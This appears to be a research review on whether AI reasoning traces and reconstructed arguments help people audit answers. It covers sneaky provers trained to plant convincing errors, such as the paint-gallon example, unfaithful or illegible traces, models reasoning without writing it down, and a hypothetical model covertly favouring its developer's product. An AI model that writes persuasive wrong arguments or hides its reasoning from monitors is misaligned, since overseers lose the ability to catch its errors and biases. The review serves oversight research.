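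To test whether people benefited, the researchers had 75 contractors judge a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions. The contractors had 45 seconds for each solution and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. Excluding four contractors who did no better than chance left 15,983 judgements.

For comparison, they also trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answers were right. People judged these solutions less accurately and more slowly. The decline was steepest on problems the model couldn't solve reliably, where checking matters most.

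As the rounds of the prover-verifier game went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those of the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics, and more of them were correct. But the prover solved fewer problems than one trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. A later paper puts it at about 20 percentage points, with 60% accuracy compared to 80%.

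Training worked when the verifier had used between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's computing power. A verifier that had used 1/10,000 made training unstable and led to poor solutions, and one as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool. The researchers had not tuned the settings for every size, so these limits may not be firm.

The game also trains a model to deceive. In one sneaky solution, two flatmates have 1,150 square feet to paint, and a gallon covers 400. The model divides 1,150 by 400 and writes 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three and each pay $100 instead of $75. The other steps follow correctly. A reconstruction that copied "3.25 gallons" as an intermediate conclusion would look orderly, but the reader would still have to redo the division to find the error.

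In a pilot that the researchers call potentially flawed, people seemed to get worse at judging sneaky solutions as training went on. Ten contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the result. The main test gave people only 45 seconds, so it measures how much they grasp quickly. A careful auditor with half an hour might do equally well with both kinds of solution.

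### A second model that rewrites the solution

Kirchner and colleagues call a solution "legible" if a reader can tell whether it is correct, regardless of how the model arrived at it. They warned that training the chain of thought to be legible could limit accuracy and encourage a model to hide its intentions. They suggested leaving the chain of thought as it is and training a second model to turn it into a readable proof.

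Kim and Lee (2026) built such a translator in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained a small model to solve arithmetic problems, then froze it and trained another copy to rewrite its solutions for a verifier. A "sneaky" translator, given the correct answer so that it could avoid it, wrote convincing solutions with wrong answers.

The solver answered 57.0% of the test problems correctly, and the translator preserved that accuracy, with 56.9% of the translated solutions correct. A prover trained with a version of the 2024 method reached only 22.3%. Kim and Lee point out that this prover couldn't reason before writing its proof, which may explain much of its low score. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates the legibility tax.

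This is the closest trained equivalent to argument reconstruction, but Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it has the same final answer as the original, as 99.8% did. A translation can meet that standard without being faithful to the original text or to the solver's computation. The translator could discard the solver's argument and write a new one for the same answer. A reader could use the new argument to check the answer but would learn little about the solver's reasoning.

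The danger is greatest when the solver is wrong, as it was on 43% of the test problems, because the translator must keep the wrong answer and might mislead more the better it writes. Kim and Lee address this through the reward. When the solver's answer is right, the translator is rewarded for convincing the verifier more than its other attempts do. When the answer is wrong, it is penalized by the same amount for doing so. In principle, this trains the translator to leave a bad argument looking bad, and a system that reconstructs arguments should do the same. However, this training requires known answers, which are easy to get for school arithmetic but much harder for a diagnosis or a policy recommendation.

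Kim and Lee observed that the translations became shorter and more structured as training continued. They did not test the translations with people, so nobody knows yet whether readers find more errors in them than in the originals.

### What weaker models can do with a trace

Most reasoning models are trained mainly for correct answers, as the less legible prover was. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* examines how useful the resulting traces are to weaker models. It uses 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school admission tests. It measures length, redundancy, backtracking and a property it calls transfer utility.

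They took a trace that led to a correct answer and cut it off at successive points. At each cut, a small model read the problem and the trace so far, then tried to finish the solution. The trace's score is how often the small model got the right answer, averaged over all the cuts. A trace will score badly if it skips steps that only a strong model can fill in, even if it is short and tidy.

A trace could score well by giving the answer away early. To check for this, the researchers left out every portion in which the correct answer had already appeared, and the ranking of models stayed similar, with an average correlation of 0.84. A second score measures how evenly the help is spread through the trace. Models that did well on the first score tended to do worse on the second (a correlation of −0.51).

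More accurate models tended to have slightly less useful traces (−0.39). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th of 12 for transfer utility, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which were also among the most accurate, ranked first and third.

The researchers then asked small models to judge whether whole traces were correct. Some wrong traces contained an error that Gemini 2.5 Pro had planted, and others were natural failures on problems that most of the 12 models got wrong. The table shows how many wrong mathematics traces one of these small models, Phi-3-Mini, detected for five of the models that wrote the traces.

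| Model that wrote the trace | Its accuracy on all tasks | Transfer rank (of 12) | Planted errors detected | Natural errors detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 77% | 35% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 88% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 83% | 81% |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 70% | 53% |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 76% | 85% |

In mathematics, transfer utility correlated strongly with the precision of Phi-3-Mini's warnings (0.90 for planted errors and 0.87 for natural ones), though these correlations compare only 11 models. When traces had higher transfer utility, Phi-3-Mini raised fewer false alarms and caught more of the wrong traces. The smallest checker, Llama-3.2-1B, instead caught fewer planted errors in traces with higher transfer utility, and its judgements of those traces were worse than chance overall.

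The benefit also depended on the subject. On the law-school tests with planted errors, more useful traces improved Phi-3-Mini's precision but not its detection rate. On graduate-level science, no benefit remained after the researchers accounted for length. The small models performed close to chance there, probably because checking a scientific claim often takes knowledge that the trace doesn't contain, however clearly it is written.

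The drop from 77% to 35% for GPT-OSS-120B raises doubts about whether the findings of Zhou and Lim and their colleagues, whose experiments used only planted errors, apply to natural ones. Part of the drop occurred because the natural errors came from harder problems, and for QwQ-32B the natural errors were easier to detect. But like the tests of PARC, these results suggest that success with planted errors does not reliably predict success with a model's own mistakes.

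Current training methods may not correct the problem. Among correct answers, the scores from three reward models, which rate outputs during training, had almost no relation to transfer utility. Developers who want legible traces would probably have to reward legibility directly.

The researchers tested no human readers, and people may want something different from what helps small models. Longer traces tended to have higher transfer utility (a correlation of 0.68), and the two top-ranked models wrote some of the longest, but experienced users in the survey by Chen and colleagues complained about length and branching. A person may stop reading a trace of thousands of words that a small model can use, so a trace that suits an automated checker may still need a shorter version for people. Shortening it safely requires knowing which steps a human reader can do without, which transfer utility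 doesn't measure.

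## Whether reading the reasoning makes people more accurate or only more convinced

In the error-finding experiments, readers looked for mistakes. An overseer also has to decide whether to accept an answer, and reasoning can sway that decision without improving it. Reasoning that informs people should lead them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, while reasoning that only persuades them will lead them to accept more of both. To tell these effects apart, an experiment has to measure how often people accept right answers separately from how often they accept wrong ones.

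### Five ways to present an exam answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, did this with 125 high-school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an explanation but probably not enough to solve the problems. The problems came from a difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Each of five formats had 25 readers:

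- **Answer only.**
- **Full trace**, followed by the answer.
- **Summary** of the trace, in under 250 words.
- **One-sided explanation**: a second model's case for the answer, written after the fact.
- **Two-sided explanation**: the second model's reasons why the answer might be right and why it might be wrong.

| Format | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
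| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and after-the-fact explanations persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only the two-sided explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support only part of this. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of both kinds of answer. But the full trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. Readers of the trace judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same as readers of the two-sided explanation.

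The paper measures false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This share was 47.3% for the answer alone and between 40.9% and 43.9% for the other four formats, which is consistent with the previous result.

People accepted wrong answers least often with the two-sided explanation. But its 7-point advantage over the answer alone is about one standard error, because each format had only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so it could easily be chance. Even the best formats were only 10 points better than guessing.

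Whether the two-sided format is worth using also depends on how often the model is right. Suppose it is right 95% of the time and people accept answers at the rates in the table. Out of 1,000 answers, readers of the two-sided explanation would accept about 23 wrong ones, compared with about 27 for readers of the trace. But they would reject about 307 right answers, compared with about 238 for readers of the trace. Real readers would probably adjust to a more reliable model, but the two-sided format could still lead them to reject many more right answers.

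People also said beforehand whether they knew how to solve each problem. Among those who thought they could solve it given time, the two-sided explanation gave the highest accuracy (64.0%, compared with 47.4% for the answer alone). Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, it gave the lowest (61.5%, compared with 80.0%). The second result may rest on very few judgements, since 8 correct out of 13 would give 61.5%. It still suggests a risk for expert auditors, who could abandon a correct view after reading a list of objections.

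Readers called full traces helpful less often than any other format. But they correctly judged whether the answer was right 66.7% of the time when they found the trace unhelpful, compared with 55.8% when they found it helpful. Based on the published rates, about 56% of the answers were wrong when readers found the trace unhelpful, and about 45% when they found it helpful. A confusing trace may be a weak sign of a wrong answer, which fits the earlier finding that traces with more abandoned steps are less likely to reach a correct answer. Readers lose that sign when a reconstruction turns a confusing trace into eight clean lines.

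### Objections need a target

Most reconstructions, including the table for the beam argument and GAAR's output, present only the case for the conclusion. Their readers are in much the same position as readers of the one-sided explanation, who accepted more wrong answers than anyone else in the experiment.

An argument graph can include objections to an answer, but if the reasoning trace contains none, the graph won't either unless someone adds them.

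The two-sided explanations show how easily added objections can be empty. In the paper's example, R1 correctly gives the value of an integral as π²/4 − 2. The reasons against this answer include that someone might misapply a symmetry rule, and that the result would be π²/4 + 2 if someone computed an intermediate integral as −1 instead of 1. R1 made neither mistake, and similar warnings could apply to almost any calculation. The prompt required reasons against every answer, so the model had to write some even when there was no real objection.

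"Two beams may share the load" is a better objection than "The arithmetic might be wrong" because it identifies what to check. Specific objections like this might help people more than the generic ones in this experiment did, but that is conjecture.

The evidence is stronger that people benefit from hearing both sides when each side argues in earnest. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after either a debate between two AI advisers or advice from a single AI that argued for the wrong answer half the time. They were more accurate after the debate, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. One-sided advice may also become more harmful as models improve. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier work in which judges agreed more often with stronger one-sided advisers and became less accurate as a result.

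Using a model as the judge doesn't avoid the problem. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), explanations lowered the rejection rates of 14 model judges by 12.5 to 13.8 points for wrong answers and by about 11 points for right ones, and the judges didn't clearly get better at telling the two apart. Debate may not help models either. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that model judges did no better with debate than with one-sided advice.

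### Doing worse without noticing

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, ran a larger, preregistered experiment with 559 people. Each person answered ten LSAT-style logic questions with help from an AI assistant that got only five of them right on its own. One group saw just the assistant's answers. Another read a full reasoning trace and could then press a button to reveal the answer. The third saw a summary of the reasoning together with the answer.

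| Measure | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 187 | 183 | 189 |
| Questions answered correctly (of 10) | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Their own estimate of that score | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust in the assistant (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| How interesting and exciting it was (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.31 |

Summaries raised trust without improving scores. Full traces raised trust by about as much, but scores were about 0.7 of a question lower. Full-trace readers also overestimated themselves most. Their estimates were no higher than anyone else's, so they overestimated more because they did worse without noticing, not because they became more convinced of their own success. In every group, people were only about 5 to 7 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, when they were right than when they were wrong.

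Fernandes and colleagues attribute the overestimates to people mistaking the ease of reading fluent text for their own understanding. Their evidence is that people who found the assistant more interesting and exciting overestimated themselves more, which accounted for part of the link between traces and overestimation. Trust didn't explain any more of that link.

That evidence is indirect because the experiment measured interest and excitement rather than ease of reading. People also gave these ratings after the task, so those who felt they had done well may have rated the assistant more generously. About a tenth of the full-trace readers described the trace as a burden, which does not suggest that it was easy to read.

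The length of the full traces may not explain why people who read them scored lower. Those traces came from a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, while the other two groups saw output from GPT-5. The researchers chose questions on which both models scored the same, but the models could still differ in how they wrote and which mistakes they made. The finding that summaries raised trust without raising scores is more secure, because the summaries and the answers shown alone both came from GPT-5.

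Participants' descriptions of how they used the assistant suggest why the reasoning helped so little. In the full-trace group, 35% mainly took their answers from the assistant, and only 21% worked out an answer first and then compared it with the model's reasoning. In the summary group, those shares were 28% and 29%.

### Experiments in which explanations helped

By contrast, in another experiment with law-school questions, reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 72.5% of questions correctly when they saw a language model's explanations and 48.5% when they saw only its predictions. People who saw explanations were more accurate both when the model's prediction was correct (89.2% versus 62.5%) and when it was wrong (47.5% versus 27.5%).

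These rates imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from accepting more right answers, and one third from correcting wrong ones. People who saw only predictions had rejected more than a third of the correct ones, so they had a lot to gain from being persuaded. The explanations also helped people detect errors, but they still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

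Other experiments found less benefit. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). According to the paper, the higher acceptance of correct advice should not be taken as a sign that people could tell good advice from bad.

In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that explanations tied to specific pieces of evidence did not make people rely on wrong advice more than they did without explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to report the same experiment, found no sign that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

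Across these studies, explanations most consistently lead people to accept more right answers. Their effect on how people handle wrong answers ranges from slightly harmful to clearly helpful. An auditor's main job is to catch wrong answers, so an overall gain in accuracy is not enough to recommend a display.

### Tidiness and length

Ratings are an even poorer basis for choosing a display. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) compared raw R1 traces, summaries of them, explanations based on them, and traces that a program built from the relevant facts so that every step was correct. Twenty-five people rated each type on five questions about the timing of events. On a scale of 1 to 5, the raw traces averaged about 3.4 for qualities such as clarity and predictability, while the others scored between 4.2 and 4.9. The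 raw traces were also rated the most mentally demanding, at 4.65, while the others scored between 2.3 and 2.9.

The study didn't ask anyone to find an error, and people can prefer a format that doesn't help them check, as some readers did in the experiment by Lim and colleagues. When asked whether the reasoning had no major gaps or missing steps, people rated the summaries 4.54 and the raw traces 3.33, even though the summaries were supposed to be under 100 words and almost certainly left out steps that the traces contained. Readers may have lost track of those steps in the raw text, or they may have judged completeness by how smoothly the text read. Either way, a reconstruction that neatly lists the premises could look complete when an important one is missing.

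Shorter text isn't always easier to judge, though. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, gave 24 working professionals 15 short reasoning problems with answers and explanations from GPT-5. Seven of the answers had a planted error. People caught an estimated 25% of the errors in short responses, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones.

The intervals around these estimates are wide: 13% to 42% for short responses, 36% to 71% for medium and 17% to 49% for long. The seven wrong responses are spread over three lengths, so each estimate depends on only two or three texts. Even the long responses have at most 150 words, so the results don't show how long a reconstruction of a trace with hundreds of steps should be.

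The researchers introduced the error by changing only the final conclusion, so it no longer matched the steps before it. Some participants noticed "a switch at the end", but in most judgements of the short and long responses, participants accepted the wrong conclusion. A reconstruction with a validity check could help, provided it shows the mismatch instead of adding a connecting premise to repair it.

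### Would trained auditors do better?

Most of these readers were members of the public with limited time. In the study by Palod and colleagues, sessions lasted about 20 minutes and covered eight hard exam problems. An auditor with an afternoon, a checklist and permission to inspect the beam should do better. None of the experiments above tested such a person, and they offer only indirect evidence about expertise.

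Some of the evidence is discouraging. Friedman and colleagues recruited people from fields such as finance, healthcare and consulting. Most regularly did analytical work, but the group still missed many wrong conclusions. In the study by Fernandes and colleagues, the 39 people who had taken the law-school test before scored slightly lower than the others (5.56 compared with 5.95). That difference could be chance, and taking a test is not training in how to audit. People who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their thinking more when working with AI also tended to overestimate their scores more. The correlation was weak (0.18), but it suggests that employers can't find good auditors by asking people how careful they are.

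Other evidence is more hopeful. In Park and colleagues' experiment on moral verdicts, annotators with definitions of the errors recognized far more of them than the online workers did. The annotators had an easier task, because they were checking for an error they knew was supposed to be there, but a checklist of error types, such as a missing premise, still seems worth testing. Knowledge of the subject also helps. The human reviewers who rejected the false claim about null characters knew how the program's functions worked, and no display could have replaced that knowledge.

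### Changing the order and the wording

Fernandes and colleagues propose asking users for their own reasoning before showing them the model's, for example with the question "What do you think?" while the model is still working. They didn't test this. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), reviewing earlier research, reports that "cognitive forcing" (designs that make people think before they accept advice) may reduce over-reliance but require extra effort.

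The order in which people see the reasoning and form their own view probably matters. The full-trace group could form an answer before revealing the model's, but they had already seen its reasoning by then, and they still had the lowest scores. An auditor should therefore commit to a view before seeing either the reconstruction or the model's answer.

Auditors often won't be able to work out an answer themselves, but they may be able to say what it should depend on. Someone who is asked what determines whether a beam can hold a load might write down the beam's rating, the weight of the load and the number of beams. They can then more easily notice if the reconstruction leaves out the number of beams. This adaptation is conjecture, but researchers could test it with little effort.

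Displays should also avoid adding expressions of confidence that the trace doesn't justify. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people answers to factual questions, some with flawed reasoning. The flaws lowered acceptance from 94% to 86%. A single sentence about the model's confidence had a larger effect. Acceptance was 96% when the model sounded sure and 84% when it sounded unsure. Accepting an answer after flawed reasoning wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the answer in the paper's example is still right. Showing the reasoning at once, after a delay or only on request made no significant difference, so hiding it behind a button is unlikely to make people much less susceptible to it.

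Linking premises to their sources is reasonable, but the links can also mislead. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but citations can increase trust even when they give weak support. A link helps auditors only if they open it and check that the source supports the premise.

An organization that adopts any of these designs can test it on its own auditors. It could mix answers it knows to be wrong into their ordinary work, then count how many wrong answers the auditors accept and how many right ones they reject.

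## Whether the written argument is the one that produced the answer

An auditor can check every step of an argument correctly and still not know whether that argument led the model to its answer. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested a small part of this question, whether people can tell which sentences in a trace influenced a later one. Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 four-option questions. They were right 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%.

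### Deleting a sentence

The traces came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B solving school arithmetic problems. To measure influence, Levy and colleagues picked a target sentence, deleted one earlier sentence, left everything else in place and had the model write the target again. The model always chose its most probable next word, so any change had to come from the deletion. A language model then rated how similar the new sentence was to the old one. A rating of 2 or less out of 10 counted as influence, and 8 or more counted as no influence.

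Participants read the trace up to a target sentence and tried to pick the one of four earlier sentences that had influenced it. As a hint, they saw how the target would begin if that sentence were missing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. People who took longer did no better, and neither did people with a technical background. Scores averaged 38% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 21% on Qwen3's, although only about 25 questions came from each model.

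The most popular answer was right on 40% of the questions (the paper's abstract gives 42%). Levy and colleagues call this kind of consensus a "shared illusion". But if the questions were independent, guessing would score that high less than 2% of the time, so readers as a group have some sense of what influences what.

One question shows why the task was so hard. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." An earlier sentence in the trace gives the length of a sprint, but deleting it made no difference, presumably because the model could still read the length in the problem. The target sentence depended instead on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model began by considering what to find first.

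The method therefore measures what makes the model write a particular sentence next, not what supports it. In the beam trace, deleting step 6, "The load is 1,200 kg", might not stop the model from writing 1,200 × 9.81, because the question gives the same figure. The method would then find that step 6 had no influence, even though the calculation depends on that premise.

A method that looks only at the most probable sentence can also make a tiny effect look large. In a problem about buying glasses, the model works out a total of $64 and then writes "Wait, is that right?" When the researchers deleted the opening words, "Okay, let's see", the model went straight to its conclusion. It may have been almost equally likely to check or to finish, in which case any small change could have tipped it. The method can't distinguish such a near-tie from a strong dependence on the deleted words.

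The 29% therefore shows that people are bad at predicting the effect of a deletion, but not that they misread the argument. This weakness matters most to someone who treats the trace as an account of the model's behaviour. The model's check of the $64 depended partly on three words of filler, but a reader would naturally assume that the model made the check because something about the calculation seemed doubtful.

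The test also left out many of the most obvious links. The researchers couldn't test deleting the sentence just before the target, because a model that always picks the most probable words would write it again. In the beam trace, that would exclude the link from "11,772 N" to "over the limit".

### Hiding a sentence from the model's attention

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured a sentence's influence on later sentences without deleting it. As a language model writes each word, a mechanism called attention determines how much it draws on each earlier word. The researchers blocked all attention to one sentence and recorded how much the probabilities of the words in each later sentence changed. The average change across a later sentence is a score for how strongly that sentence depends on the blocked one.

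Bogdan and colleagues checked these scores against a slower method. They reran each trace 100 times from just before a sentence, kept the runs in which the model wrote something with a different meaning there, and counted how often a given later sentence still appeared. On 20 mathematics traces from a 14-billion-parameter model, the two methods agreed only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They point out that the methods measure partly different things, since rerunning captures indirect effects as well as direct ones.

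In one trace, the attention scores matched what a reader would expect. The problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20. It then converts the number to decimal, gets 19, notices the conflict and explains that leading zeros don't count. Hiding the sentence in which the model decides to recheck the 20 markedly affected the sentence in which it notices the conflict and the final explanation. The researchers chose this single example to illustrate their methods.

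Lee and colleagues ran a broader comparison for ReasoningFlow, their scheme of labelled steps and links. They used the attention scores to predict which steps their graphs connect in QwQ-32B's traces on competition mathematics. The scores predicted these links better than random guessing, but not significantly better than connecting each step to its nearest neighbours. The distance between steps seems to explain most of the agreement between the scores and the graphs.

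They conclude that causal dependencies inside the model don't match the structure of the text. That may be true, but there are other explanations. Blocking attention puts the model in a situation that didn't occur in training, as Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge. If the trace repeats a premise, hiding one copy may change little. Averaging over a whole sentence also dilutes the effect on the one number that depends on the premise, because most of the other words would have been the same without it.

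A language model drew the graphs and made mistakes. If it tended to choose nearby steps in unclear cases, those mistakes would make the nearest-neighbour rule look better. When a statement is repeated, the graphs also normally link to its first occurrence, whereas the model being studied may use the most recent one.

An argument graph and a measure of causal influence could disagree even if both were perfect, because a conclusion can depend logically on a step that did not cause the model to write it. The two causal methods also agree only weakly with each other, so neither is a good standard for judging an argument graph. That alone is enough reason not to attribute the disagreement to the text yet.

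A more direct test would change what a step claims instead of hiding it. Someone could replace 11,772 N in the beam trace with 9,772 N and let the model continue. If it still wrote "over the limit", the comparison with the rating probably didn't decide the answer. But the model might also have corrected the wrong product without writing the correction down.

### Steps that moved the answer and steps the argument needs

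The rerunning method can also measure how much a sentence affects the final answer. Bogdan and colleagues found that sentences that make a plan or reconsider an earlier step tended to have larger effects than sentences that calculate or recall facts. In the trace about 66666, the chance of a correct answer jumped when the model decided to convert the number to decimal. Most of the calculations after that followed predictably from this choice.

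A reconstruction deletes plans and second thoughts because they aren't premises. It may therefore leave out the sentences that did most to determine the answer. Omitting them doesn't weaken the argument, but it makes the reconstruction a poor explanation of how the model reached the answer.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* gives the importance of a step an exact definition, called its advantage:

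advantage = (chance of reaching the same answer with the step) − (chance just before the step)

In one geometry trace, the model twice writes, in similar sentences, that it may have made a mistake. The first time, its chance of reaching its eventual answer doesn't change. The second time, it finds a sign error in the position of a point, and the chance rises from about 52% to 94%. The researchers estimated each chance by letting the model finish the trace 50 times from that stage.

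In traces from a small model with its thinking mode off, only 1.8% of steps clearly changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. The researchers trained other models to find these steps from the text and checked the 0.5% of steps that each model ranked highest. In traces with wrong answers, between 55% and 60% of those picks were correct, close to the best that the noisy measurements allow. In traces with right answers, only 8% to 16% were correct, when about 72% was possible. The result for wrong answers may overstate how well the method works, because the influential step is often just the statement of the final answer, which is easy to spot.

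A step can be logically necessary and still have no advantage. In the beam trace, a competent model that has reached step 7 will almost certainly multiply 1,200 by 9.81, so writing the multiplication down barely changes the chance of "unsafe", but the argument fails without it. Using advantage to decide which steps to cut from a trace could therefore remove necessary premises. An argument graph could also mislead someone who used it to explain the model's behaviour, because it could highlight steps that had no effect on the answer.

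### Right answers with invalid traces

In school arithmetic, a program can check whether a trace is a valid derivation of its answer. The September 2026 study *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* trained small models, about the size of GPT-2, on computer-generated problems with correct solutions. One problem gives the number of manatees in each salt marsh and the number of each organ in each manatee, then asks how many organs are in one marsh. The program that generated the problem has a record of which quantities each step should use, so it can check the inputs as well as the arithmetic.

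The training problems needed at most 15 operations. At 15, 0.5% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. The share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23, the hardest level. At that level, 750 of 2,376 correct answers had invalid traces. Just over half of those traces passed every check of form and arithmetic, and failed only when the program compared them with the problem. Nearly all of these used the wrong quantity in some step.

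The checker rejects some valid reasoning. In the manatee problem, the number of salivary glands in each manatee equals the number of manatees in each marsh. A trace that used one of these in place of the other would fail, although the substitution is sound. Another 352 of the 750 traces failed because the checker couldn't parse them. Some correct answers are also lucky, since answers can only be whole numbers from 0 to 22 and always answering zero would be right about 15% of the time. If traces that contained errors reached the right answer equally often, luck would explain about half of the 750.

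A second experiment gives better evidence that a trace can be useful without being a readable argument. The researchers trained models on damaged traces and compared them with a model that wrote no trace.

| Traces used in training | Accuracy at 15 operations | At 20 | At 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct traces | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
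| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Traces from other problems | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| No trace | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The models trained on scrambled sentences learned to write a jumble of word fragments and numbers followed by normal sentences. None of their traces passed the check. But the model trained with 30% of the sentences scrambled was still far more accurate than the one with no trace, so the text was helping it. Anyone who tried to reconstruct its argument would find the opening premises unreadable.

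The model that learned from other problems' traces solved 82% of problems within the training range, mostly the shorter ones, while writing about quantities from unrelated problems. The model with no trace solved 88%, so the irrelevant traces probably contributed nothing.

The researchers caution that their experiments don't measure faithfulness, and that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the model. They also warn against extrapolating directly from small models and artificial problems to the most advanced systems.

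### Complete traces and unwritten reasoning

Large models do much better on measures of whether a trace is complete. Google DeepMind's October 2025 study *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* used Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade traces from five reasoning models on difficult benchmarks, counting only traces with correct answers. Average scores ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% for legibility and from 95.3% to 99.4% for coverage.

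*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ often mix nonsensical phrases and random words into their traces before giving a perfectly coherent response. But DeepMind's study gave DeepSeek-R1 a legibility score of 99.2%. DeepMind left out wrong answers because hard problems can put a model into a confused state, and this may explain part of the difference.

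The researchers distinguish coverage from faithfulness, and one of their grading examples shows the difference. In its trace, a model uses Pythagoras' theorem to find that a triangle's longest side is 5, then rejects this, invokes a non-existent "law of triangles" and gets 2.92. Its final answer is 5. The trace gets full marks for coverage because it contains a sufficient argument for 5, even though it ends with an argument for 2.92.

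The researchers chose hard problems because a model that can't solve a problem without writing has to do part of the computation in the trace. A complete trace on such a problem is therefore some evidence that the written reasoning contributed to the answer. On an easy problem, the model may already have the answer and be writing a justification for it.

That inference gets weaker as models learn to do more reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that models reason better without a trace when their base model is better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what its trace contains. OpenAI's researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor.

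*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, December 2026) gathers further evidence that improving a model's text prediction also improves its unwritten reasoning. It calls on all leading developers to publish how the two are related in their own models, as OpenAI has. The same month, the UK AI Security Institute reported that advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to.

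A coverage score might not reveal whether the model needed its written argument to reach the answer. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out a full solution, and that solution would score just as well as one it needed. To find out, researchers have to test whether the model can solve the same problem without writing out a solution first.

### Checking the answer and checking the model

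If a reconstructed argument is valid and its premises are true, its conclusion is true, however the model reached it. People accept a proof without asking how the mathematician thought of it, and an auditor can treat a model's argument the same way.

The reply works well for mathematics. The trace about the hexadecimal number 66666 reduces to a few lines. The last four digits take four bits each, which makes 16. The first digit is 6, which is 110 in binary and takes three bits, so the total is 19. Anyone who checks these lines knows that the answer is right. The model found 19 by converting to the decimal number 419,430 and explained the leading zero only afterwards, but the proof is valid either way.

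The proof doesn't show how reliable the model is, though. This one began with 20, and a model that had memorized the answer could have written the same few lines. Someone deciding whether to trust it on the next problem needs to test it on more problems.

Recommendations are harder to audit. Suppose a company asks a model to choose between two payroll services, Alder and Birch. The model writes that both meet the company's security requirements and that Alder costs $30 a month less, so the company should choose Alder. A reconstruction adds the premise that the company should choose the cheapest service that meets its requirements, and every statement in the reconstructed argument may be true.

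Now suppose the model's developer owns Alder, and training has made the model favour the developer's products. If Birch had been cheaper, the model might still have recommended Alder, citing its customer support, and its premises would again have been true. The bias would be in which considerations the model mentioned, so checking those would not reveal it.

The reconstruction still gives the company some protection. The added premise makes price the only consideration once the requirements are met, and a reader might question that. If Alder insists on a three-year contract and Birch doesn't, the company may prefer Birch. The reader could discover this without suspecting any bias. But if Alder really is the better choice, the argument will survive every challenge and the bias will remain hidden until it does harm in another case.

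To look for a motive, an auditor has to change the situation and see whether the recommendation changes. A simple start would be to swap the two names and leave the prices and terms alone. If the model still recommended Alder, now with different reasons, the name was probably affecting its choice.

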